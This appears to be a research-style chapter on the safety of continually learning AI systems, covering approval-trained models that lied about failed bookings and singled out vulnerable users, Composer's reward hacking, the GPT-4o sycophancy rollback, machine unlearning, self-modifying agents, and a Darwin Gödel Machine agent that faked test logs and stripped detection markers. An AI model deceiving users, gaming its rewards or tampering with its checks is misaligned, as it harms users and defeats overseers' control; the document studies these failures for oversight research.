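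In another test, the model's attempt to book a ticket always failed, and users could not see the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the first model learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing in standard safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the drug and theft conversations, even when those examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data.

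The model also learned to single out vulnerable users. When only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, it identified them from descriptions of their character and behaved well with everyone else. Training favours this because it raises average approval. Suppose most users approve of honest advice 80 per cent of the time, while the vulnerable 2 per cent approve of it 40 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 80 per cent of the time. Giving everyone honest advice earns 79.2 per cent approval, and giving the vulnerable users harmful encouragement instead raises that to 80 per cent. The gain is large enough to affect training but too small to notice on a chart of average approval. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the behaviour either.

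Other models simulated all of these users, and some of the situations were deliberately artificial. The experiments therefore show what training for approval can produce, but not how often training on real people's approval would produce the same behaviour. Real users' ratings can still push a model towards flattery, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 (discussed in the next section).

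### Coding assistants that learn from live use

Cursor's accounts of its two models provide evidence from real users. Its Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues report that after training on users' responses, the model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

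Jackson and colleagues report smaller gains for Composer, the larger model, which gets a new version as often as every five hours. In tests against the earlier version, its edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. They also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended.

In one case, the training process threw out any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the chance of success is 20 per cent. Trying then gets an average reward of −0.6, which is worse than the 0 from a broken call. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

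In the other case, which was harder to spot, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it had not written. Asking is often right, but the reward did not discourage asking too much, and the rate of edits would have kept falling sharply if staff had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation because real users complain when they do not get what they need, so each attempt to cheat works as a bug report. This is convincing for faults that leave a trace users or staff can see, as both of these cases did, but much less so for a security hole that nobody finds for three months. Such a hole is closer to the failed booking that Williams and colleagues' users could not see.

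How a company records approval can add to the problem. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system for training code completion on live use. The system counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not accept it within ten seconds. If a programmer spends 15 seconds checking a suggestion for security problems and then accepts it, the system would still train the model as if the suggestion were bad. Over many updates, this favours code that looks right at a glance.

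Cursor also plans to adapt Composer to particular organisations, which could make it more useful but would tune each version to please a narrower group of users. To check whether Composer's reward still matches good work, Cursor could have experts look for serious hidden faults in 300 highly rewarded sessions each month, without seeing the scores. If the sample covered all users, a group making up 2 per cent of them would supply only about six sessions, so Cursor should take a separate sample of 300 from beginners, who are the least able to tell good code from bad.

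## Controllable as reversible: undoing what was learned

If a review finds a serious fault in the coding assistant, its makers will probably want to go back to a version without it. A system is controllable in this sense if the controller can undo what the system has learned. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* lists the ability to roll back an update among the properties that most affect how risky a learning agent is.

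People use "undo" for three jobs that differ greatly in difficulty. Rollback replaces the system's entire current state *z* with an earlier saved version. Selective removal takes out one thing the system learned and keeps the rest. This requires producing the state the system would have reached without that lesson, and nobody has a copy of that state because it never existed. Repair deals with the effects outside *z* of what the system did in the meantime, such as writing insecure code that customers have since installed.

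### Saved versions and staged release

A rollback requires a saved copy of everything that affects the system's behaviour, including its weights, memory and standing instructions. If the coding assistant has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, a copy of them takes up 200 gigabytes. A year's 1,750 versions take up 350 terabytes, which a large company can afford to store.

Restoring the weights does not change the update rule *U*. If the company goes back ten versions and resumes training with the same rewards and recorded sessions, the fault may return within a day or two. The engineers also have to correct the rewards and discard the sessions from which the assistant learned the fault.

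In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small group of users, keeps the old version running, and adds more users if nothing goes wrong. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) notes that this lets the company quickly roll users back to the old version, but that running several versions at once is complex and expensive.

Staging also slows learning. Jackson and colleagues explain that Composer's training needs large batches of data, nearly all of it from the version being trained. If only 1 per cent of users had the newest version, collecting a batch could take up to a hundred times as long. If the hospital tried a new risk model on a tenth of its patients, it would see only about three deteriorating patients a week, and would need almost half a year to notice that the share of missed cases had doubled from 10 to 20 per cent.

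### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of rolling back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

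| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback, for free users first and then for paying users |

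The order in the last row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The new instructions on Sunday night were a quick partial remedy because OpenAI could change them without replacing the model. The full rollback took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

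The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The trial worked like the first stage of a staged release, but it gave no protection because it measured approval, which sycophancy increases.

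Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try an update early, and announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time. These changes are mainly meant to catch faults before release, and none of them makes a rollback faster.

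Rolling back GPT-4o was relatively easy. OpenAI had made only five major updates of this kind in about a year, so it had a familiar version to return to, and users could see the fault themselves.

### How many people a fault reaches

A simple measure of the damage a fault can do before a rollback is

exposure = requests per hour × hours from release to completed rollback

For a system that keeps learning, the duration of a fault is measured from when the first faulty version goes into use until the last version that inherited the fault is gone.

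Suppose the coding assistant handles 400 million requests a day, as Cursor's Tab model does. If the company takes two days to trace a fault and two hours to restore an older version, the faulty version would handle about 830 million requests in those 50 hours. If the fault raised the share of insecure suggestions from 1 to 2 per cent, the assistant would make about 8.3 million extra insecure suggestions.

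An instant rollback would have reduced the exposure by only 4 per cent, while finding the fault a day sooner would have nearly halved it. Staged release reduces the number of requests that reach the faulty version. If 1 per cent of users had been on that version throughout, the exposure would have been about 8 million requests.

### Removing a note and removing a lesson from the weights

An agent that learns by writing notes is easier to roll back, because each note is a separate piece of text. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a copy of an agent's whole memory every time the agent writes to it. In tests, restoring an old copy worked much better than telling a model to ignore what it had learned since. On questions about an earlier point in a long conversation, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36 per cent with the restored memory, 19 per cent when given the whole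 history and an instruction to disregard the later part, and 2 per cent when given only the instruction, with its memory unchanged.

Finding the right version was harder. When a user asked in plain language to go back to before some event, *ChronoMem* chose exactly the right version in only 20.5 per cent of cases on one of the two benchmarks. It also deletes all later versions after a rollback, so a wrong choice may be hard to correct. A company could avoid most of this trouble by having engineers choose versions by date.

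Deleting one note may not undo its effects. If the self-editing agent records that a customer's server needs no password and then writes a script based on that note, the script remains after somebody deletes the note. The agent's owners therefore need a record of which earlier notes and code each new piece was based on. For systems that learn by updating their weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learned in use.

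But a log is not enough to remove a lesson from the weights, because later lessons build on earlier ones. Suppose a model has a single weight, starting at 0, and each lesson moves it halfway towards a target. Lesson A has a target of 8 and moves the weight to 4. Lesson B has a target of 2 and moves it to 3. Without A, lesson B would have moved the weight from 0 to 1. Subtracting A's change of 4 from the final weight of 3 gives −1 instead, because B's effect depended on where A had left the weight. In the coding assistant, billions of weights interact in this way over thousands of updates.

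### What it means to unlearn

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from the beginning. The exact standard is that nobody could distinguish the result from a model that never saw the data. Training is partly random, so the standard compares probabilities. For every set *S* of possible models,

Pr(the unlearned model is in *S*) = Pr(a model retrained without the data is in *S*)

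An approximate standard allows the two probabilities to differ by a small stated amount. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) points out that most work on language models offers no formal guarantee of either kind, because retraining takes too much compute. Researchers instead check that the model does worse on the removed data and about as well as before on everything else.

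The hospital can meet the exact standard by refitting its thirty weights without the unwanted records. For the coding assistant, even full retraining would not completely undo what was learned. Users in later sessions were responding to what the assistant had already learned, so the remaining data would still carry traces of what the company wanted to remove.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies another obstacle. Many unlearning methods use only the data to be removed, not the order in which the model learned everything. The paper shows that for a model trained in stages, the result of such a method depends on that order, so the method cannot always match retraining. When researchers trained models on the same stages in different orders and then applied unlearning, the loss of accuracy on school maths problems varied by more than 20 per cent.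 This obstacle is relevant to the coding assistant, which goes through about 1,750 stages a year.

### Whether removed knowledge comes back

In experiments on language models, removed knowledge often returns. Xu and colleagues used several methods to remove a set of texts from Yi-6B, a small open model. One method cut the model's accuracy on those texts from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the settings. A single round of fine-tuning on the same texts raised it to about 77 per cent. This is a harsh test, because any model would learn something from training on the texts again. Fine-tuning on other data also restored what the model had lost, but more slowly.

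More worryingly for a system that keeps learning, harmless data can bring removed knowledge back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors and removed what it knew about ten of them. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same ten or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. The questions about different authors did more to revive the missing names. In one case, further facts about the ten authors revived none of the names, while a few updates on questions with the same wording as the removed ones brought some back.

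Researchers had previously attributed such recovery to subject matter. *BLUR* (2025) found that removed knowledge returned more strongly when the new data overlapped more with the old. Yoon and colleagues reply that the data sets in that comparison differed in size, so some models were trained more than others. When they gave every model the same number of training steps and recorded its best score, most of the difference disappeared. In a test involving Harry Potter, training on meaningless filler text revived about as much removed knowledge as training on descriptions of the character. They suggest rewording the data in many ways before unlearning, which reduced recovery in their tests.

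The coding assistant undergoes this kind of fine-tuning as part of normal operation. If engineers removed its habit of exposing passwords, the next batch of training data would arrive within five hours and contain a lot of code in the same form.

The knowledge can also resurface without any further training. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that models that seemed to have forgotten something when asked a single question often recovered it over a conversation. Stronger unlearning appeared to help, but often by making the model's behaviour rigid rather than erasing the knowledge.

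*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how to confine chosen knowledge to particular weights during the original training, so that developers can remove those weights later. After the removal, fine-tuning took 350 steps to bring the knowledge back, the same as for a model that had never seen the material. When a standard unlearning method was used instead, fine-tuning brought the knowledge back in at most 50 steps. Confining knowledge this way works only if developers know in advance what they may want to remove, and developers of a system that keeps learning often will not.

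*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) found that removal lasts better when it changes the weights that matter for the unwanted data and spares the others. In *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026), the best version of a new method stayed close to a model that had never seen the data, even after fine-tuning on a tenth of what had been removed. This is encouraging, although the test was far shorter than a year of updates.

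Any such test should compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the facts, after both have had the same further updates. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies a different kind of model, notes that even a retrained model recovers some of the facts during later training, perhaps because it can infer them from related ones.

### What a rollback throws away

Until unlearning becomes reliable, the company will usually have to restore an entire earlier version, which discards good lessons along with bad ones. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, users also lost the fresher data it contained. Going back two days would erase what the coding assistant learned over nine or ten versions. If it had learned in that time to avoid a newly discovered security hole, the rollback would bring the hole back. The company can reduce this risk by also putting urgent fixes in a filter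 or in the assistant's standing instructions, both of which it can keep when it restores the earlier weights.

People may also have adapted to the newer version. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes how benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals build up around one exact version of a model. After a rollback, the old version's approvals apply again, but the setting it returns to has changed. If doctors have learned to act on risk scores above 30 because the new hospital model scores patients higher, they may miss patients when the old model returns and gives lower scores.

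Rollback is harder still when every user has a separate version. Suppose 100,000 customers each have an assistant that learns daily, and many of the assistants pick up the same fault on different days. The only version they have all shared is the one first released, and returning to it would erase everything each assistant has learned about its user. The alternative is to save a copy of what each assistant has learned every day. This takes little storage if the learning is kept in a page of notes, but if it is kept in 200 gigabytes of weights, the copies would take up more than seven million terabytes a year.

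When systems share what they learn, a fault removed from one can return from another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) warns that goals and values could spread between copies of a model through shared memory or shared training. The owners would therefore have to restore all the connected copies at once. A company cannot restore models that outside developers have trained on its assistant's code.

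### Effects that remain in the world

After OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o, the model no longer urged people to be impulsive, but some users may already have acted on impulse. Su and colleagues likewise do not try to undo an agent's effects on outside services. Preparing for such effects mostly means keeping records and delaying actions that cannot be undone.

| Test system | What a rollback leaves behind | What the controller can prepare |
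|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk model | Patients who went without an alert | A list of patients to reassess with the restored model |
| Video feed | Viewers' changed interests, and the clicks they produced | A label on each click showing which version was running |
| Coding assistant | Insecure code in customers' software | A record of which version wrote each accepted suggestion |
| Self-editing agent | Sent emails, deleted files and altered databases | Backups, and a delay before irreversible actions |

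For the coding assistant, such a record would let the company warn the customers who had accepted insecure code. The rollback would have taken two hours, but if customers had accepted a third of the 8.3 million extra insecure suggestions, they would still have about 2.8 million pieces of code to find and fix.

### Whether reversibility depends on detection

Critics can object that a company will not undo a fault it has not noticed. If a security hole stays hidden for three months, about 36 billion requests are exposed to it, and being able to restore an earlier version in two hours hardly matters. OpenAI acted within days because sycophancy was easy to see. It might have taken far longer to find a fault that affected only a few vulnerable users.

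A company needs less evidence of a fault before rolling back a system if the rollback would do little harm. Suppose leaving a faulty version in use would do 20 times as much harm as a rollback. The company should then roll back whenever it thinks the chance of a fault is above 5 per cent. If the rollback would destroy so much useful learning that it did half as much harm as the fault, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. Saving versions frequently and storing security fixes separately reduce what a rollback loses, so engineers can act on a tester's feeling that something is slightly off.

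### Withholding updates until somebody has reviewed them

A developer could also avoid the need to undo a lesson by delaying it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes algorithms that hold back an update until a monitor has approved the output it would be based on. The system would learn nothing from rejected outputs. Unlike a gate, which tests a finished version, the monitor would check each piece of experience before it could affect the weights. According to the paper, this would be unlikely to make systems much less capable.

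It would stop a system from learning faults that a reviewer can see at the time, but it would miss a security hole that takes three months to find. If rejected outputs have no effect on training, a system may also learn to get its outputs rejected when it would otherwise fail, much as Composer learned to break its tool calls on purpose. The developer could prevent this by penalising rejected outputs, but then the system would be learning from them.

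Overly cautious checks reject useful updates, and safety figures may not show this. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) recommends counting these rejections as well as the harmful updates that the checks let through.

*RADE* (2026) suggests a compromise for language models. New information goes into a readable memory first, the operator observes how the system uses it, and only what proves stable goes into the weights, after further tests. A bad lesson is then easy to delete during the period when the company is most likely to discover it. The coding assistant could learn a customer's conventions this way, but skills that are hard to put into words would still have to go directly into the weights.

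For the coding assistant, a definition could require engineers to restore any version from the past 90 days within two hours, with all current security fixes still working, in at least 19 of 20 unannounced drills. The company would also have to list, within a day, every customer who had accepted code from a given version. To test selective removal, engineers could teach a test copy a harmless habit, such as preferring an outdated library, and then remove it. After 20 ordinary updates, the copy should show the habit at a rate within one percentage point of that of a copy that never learned it. Based on evidence from 2025 and 2026, the assistant could probably pass the drills but would likely fail the removal test.

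## Control when the system writes its own updates

Engineers choose the coding assistant's rewards, write its tests and keep its saved versions. The self-editing agent is harder to control because it can change the code that determines what it learns. It can also change its tests, saved versions and written goal unless its owners prevent it.

A gate offers little protection if the system can edit it. Suppose an agent's edits take effect only if the edited agent passes at least 95 of 100 programming tests. An edit that lowers the pass mark to 50 leaves the agent's programming skill unchanged, so it passes. After that, an edit that makes the agent fail half the tests can pass too. The gate worked correctly each time, but nobody approved the lower pass mark.

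When a system writes its own updates, control depends on update authority, meaning who can change the weights or code, the update rule, the tests and the goal, and who can put a new version into use. The system is controllable in this sense if such changes take effect only when an outside controller approves them or when they stay within limits the controller has set. People could give a system more of this authority if it could reliably tell good changes from bad ones, a possibility theorists have studied for more than twenty years.

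### Changes that the system has proved useful

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems, a second program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility, the quantity it should maximise. Utility is typically the expected total reward from the present until the end of the machine's life, *T*:

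*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the program and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

Leaving the program alone includes continuing to search, so the machine does not automatically accept the first improvement it finds. Suppose it earns 10 points a day, has 100 days left and earns nothing on a day it spends rewriting itself. It has found a rewrite that would raise its earnings to 11 a day, but it can prove that one more day of searching will produce another that raises them to 12. Waiting for the better rewrite earns 10 + 0 + 98 × 12 = 1,186 points. Installing the first now and the second later earns 0 + 11 + 0 + 97 × 12 = 1,175, so the machine waits. Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine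 makes is the best available in this sense, given its axioms and resources.

The machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful, either because no proof follows from its axioms or because the proof takes too long to find. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a proof about the outside world rests on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. If the axioms put the share of hostile users at 1 per cent and the true share is 10 per cent, the machine can prove that a rewrite is useful when it actually does harm.

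The design also gives people no say once the machine is running. If its designers made a mistake in the utility function, the machine would correct it only after proving that the correction is useful according to the mistaken function.

### Why a system cannot simply trust its successor

A program that replaces its own proof searcher has to rely on proofs it has not yet seen. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, where "tiling" means that each agent approves a successor much like itself. The difficulty arises in five steps:

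1. The parent agent acts only if it has proved, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system.
3. The parent can prove that the successor will take an action only if *T* proves the action safe.
4. To conclude that the successor's actions really will be safe, the parent also needs the principle "if *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe".
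5. *T* cannot supply that principle. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ itself.

The parent cannot avoid this problem by checking all the successor's proofs in advance, because a successor limited to what its parent had already worked out would hardly be an improvement. So the parent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

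The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence *L*, which says "if *T* proves *L*, then φ". If *T* proved *L*, it could also prove that it had done so, and φ would follow. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves φ". Now suppose *T* can also prove that φ is true if *T* proves it. Together these give "if *T* proves *L*, then φ", which is *L*. So *T* has proved *L*, and φ follows. This works for any φ, so a system that assumed everything it proves is true could prove that 1 = 2.

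One solution is for each successor to use a slightly weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But an agent that started with 100 such levels could approve only 100 generations, which would last about three weeks at the coding assistant's pace. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid this weakening, but they have strange side effects. In one, the agent's formal system implies that standard set theory contains a contradiction. They presented these constructions to prove that the obstacle is not absolute, not as designs for real agents.

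Later work relaxes different parts of the problem. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) builds logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the theorem's assumptions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact proof with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

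The obstacle matters less if the program that checks the agent's edits stays the same. Suppose the self-editing agent has to submit a proof with every edit, and a program on a separate machine checks each proof. The agent's owners need to trust that program, but it does not have to prove anything about itself. Amin argues along these lines in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that requiring changes to carry proofs makes it possible to prove properties of systems that modify themselves. The drawback is that the agent can never improve the checker, so people have to do that.

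### Whether a system would keep its goal

An agent that can edit its own goal could choose one that is easier to satisfy. Suppose its goal is to produce working programs, and it can make about 100 a month. If it changed its goal to writing as many lines of code as possible, it could write 10,000 lines a month but would produce only 20 working programs. Whether it makes the change depends on which goal it uses to compare the two futures. If it judges both by its current goal, the change lowers its score from 100 to 20. If it judges each future by the goal it would have then, the change raises its score from 100 to 10,000.

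Everitt and colleagues' *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) analyses such choices for agents that can change how they will act later and agents that can change their utility function. In this model, self-modification is harmless if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that fails to foresee those effects may accidentally change itself for the worse. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that a particular kind of forward-looking agent would not choose to change its utility function.

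"Harmless" here means harmless according to the agent's original goal. If that goal was wrong, the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to stop people from correcting it, so designers have to pursue corrigibility separately.

The theory also describes agents that calculate the value of each change, which language models are not built to do. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests after saving notes on ordinary programming work, although it had not decided to abandon any goal. A proof that an ideal agent would keep its goal is therefore weak evidence that the self-editing agent would keep its own.

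### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use computability theory to argue that nobody can be sure of controlling a sufficiently capable system (*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, 2016; published in a journal in 2021). Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever cause harm. Take any harmless program *P* and write a new program that runs *P* and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if *P* finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

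The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about control depends on several premises.

The argument assumes a machine that could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. No real computer can do this, because its memory is finite. A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ states, so a program that runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input must be repeating itself. This helps little in practice, because even 300 bits give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

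The argument also requires the checker to be right about every program. Engineers usually use a checker that approves only programs it can verify and rejects the rest, including many harmless ones. For example, if a language gives every loop a fixed maximum number of repeats, all programs written in it finish. Similarly, the self-editing agent's owners could let it change only listed settings, each within a permitted range, and check every combination or prove a limit that holds for all of them.

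A third premise, that containing a system means predicting what it will do, does not always hold. If the agent's account cannot write to the folder that holds its tests, its owners can be confident that it will not change them, whatever its code does. This depends on the operating system having no exploitable flaw, and on nobody giving the agent the password to an account that can write there. Either condition can fail, but neither is undecidable in the way that the behaviour of arbitrary programs is.

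The proof also assumes a definition of harm precise enough for a program to check. Writing that definition is probably the harder problem in practice. An agent can still send a damaging email even if all its loops finish.

So the argument rules out a universal checker but leaves controllable systems possible. Designers can build only systems whose properties they can check, and the disagreement is over whether such systems would be useful enough for companies to choose them. For example, verifying that a large language model has no access to its own tests is much easier than verifying how it will behave in every situation, which nobody can currently do.

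### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with experiments. The system starts with one coding agent, built around a language model with fixed weights. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the records of its test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the copy on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

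After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, while the first agent solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features included more precise editing tools and the ability to make several attempts and choose the best.

The gains were real, though picking the highest scorer exaggerates them. On the smaller set of Polyglot problems used during the search, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full set, probably in part because some of the winning agent's score was luck. But the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the score on SWE-bench rose from 19 to 59.5 per cent.

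Zhang and colleagues withheld much of the control over updates from the agents. The agents could not change how the archive worked or how the system chose parents, and they ran in isolated environments with time limits. But the system evaluated each change automatically, without human approval.

A separate experiment showed how agents can interfere with their own tests. The language model sometimes made up the results of tools it had not used. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that helped develop the system, describes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* how an agent faked a record of passing tests it had never run, then later read the record and treated the tests as passed. The researchers therefore ran the system with a score that rewarded agents for not faking tool use. To detect fakes, they had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool, then looked for those markers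 in the model's text.

One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found this kind of cheating more common when they didn't. Hiding the code was not enough, because the markers were in code that the agents could edit.

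The researchers caught the cheating because the archive kept a record of every change. A reviewer can check a few hundred short edits this way, but would find it much harder with an agent that had rewritten itself thousands of times.

Later systems have given agents more authority. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that generates modifications, which brings them closer to the hard case at the start of this section.

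### Replacing proof with a risk budget

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a new agent without requiring evidence that it is better than its parent. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires a statistical certificate before a change takes effect, and uses an error budget like the hospital's to limit the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement.

The certificate works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of its current stake, such as 20 per cent, that the new version will beat the old one on the next test task. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore accept the change when the stake reaches 20 and keep its error rate to 5 per cent, however often the stake is checked. If the new version wins 60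 per cent of the tasks on which the two differ, this takes about 150 such tasks. With one of the schedules that Wu and colleagues suggest, the tenth change needs a stake of 2,200, which takes about 380 such tasks at the same win rate.

Wu and colleagues tested a numerical integration program that repeatedly changed its own settings. They ran it 2,000 times under each rule, for 40 rounds each time.

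| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with at least one change that brought no improvement | Problems solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick check on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| The check plus a certificate with a 5% error rate each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| The check plus a certificate within a total risk budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Certificates clearly helped here, but the total budget gave no benefit beyond a 5 per cent limit on each test. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even the quick check made no errors. In artificial simulations, the budget reduced errors from 3–4 per cent of runs to 0.2 per cent or less, but nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference. It also rejected some useful changes, so the final results were slightly worse. Wu and colleagues report these limits and treat their earlier results on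 training image classifiers as exploratory only.

They then tested the procedure on two attempted changes to a real image classifier. The gate accepted the first, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65 to 77 per cent, and rejected the second, which made almost no difference. This shows that the procedure can run from start to finish, but two attempts are little evidence of its error rate over years of use.

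Limiting the chance of accepting even one bad change can be too strict for a system that changes constantly. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad. The paper compares its gate, TRUST, with one that accepts any change that raises the test score. On three benchmarks with two language models, the share of accepted changes that made the agent worse averaged 2.8 per cent with TRUST and 45.6 per cent with the simpler gate. But if the coding assistant accepted 1,750 changes a year, even a 5 per cent limit would allow about 87 unacceptable ones, which is too many if some concern security.

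TRUST also lets a language model read each proposal and influence how much of the error budget to spend on it. The total is fixed, so bad advice from the model can waste the budget but cannot increase it. This is a good example of giving a system some authority within a limit it cannot change.

Both guarantees depend on the system being unable to tamper with the gate. Wu and colleagues call for a protected layer containing the evaluator, access to the test data, the certificate code and the budget record. Candidate changes must not be able to rewrite or bypass this layer, and any change to it needs a separate justification. By this standard, the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine should have been inside the protected layer.

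### Changes that make a system harder to teach

A change can improve a system's score now but make the system worse at learning later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call this the utility–learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025). They measure the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the family can fit under every possible yes-or-no labeling. For example, the family of models that classify points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree *d* has VC dimension *d* + 1.

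Suppose an agent fits a polynomial to 20 examples and raises the degree whenever this improves the fit. At degree 19 it can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit no longer shows that it has learned anything. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent is guaranteed to learn from enough data, whatever the data are like, only if the set of all models it could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension.

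They propose two gates. A change must reduce the error on separate validation data by a sufficient margin, and the new model must belong to a family, fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*. The required reduction is 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest real improvement that counts and ε allows for chance. Ignoring constant factors,

ε ≈ √((*K* + log(1/δ)) / *n*)

for *n* validation cases and a probability of error δ. With *K* = 30, *n* = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.02, a change would have to cut the measured error by about 13 percentage points. With a million cases, 3 points would be enough. The hospital could not meet this requirement, since few refits of its model would improve it by so much.

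The theorem covers the worst case. Large neural networks often learn well even though they can fit random labels, so exceeding a cap on capacity does not mean learning will fail. The theorem also assumes that data always come from the same distribution. Its practical lesson is that a better validation score is weak evidence if the agent can keep enlarging the set of models it chooses from.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the idea to human correction. Feedback and safety training work only if the system can still learn from them. A system that improves its score by making itself less responsive to new lessons may also become less responsive to its owners. An owner can test for this by giving the release version and the current version the same correction and comparing how much each changes.

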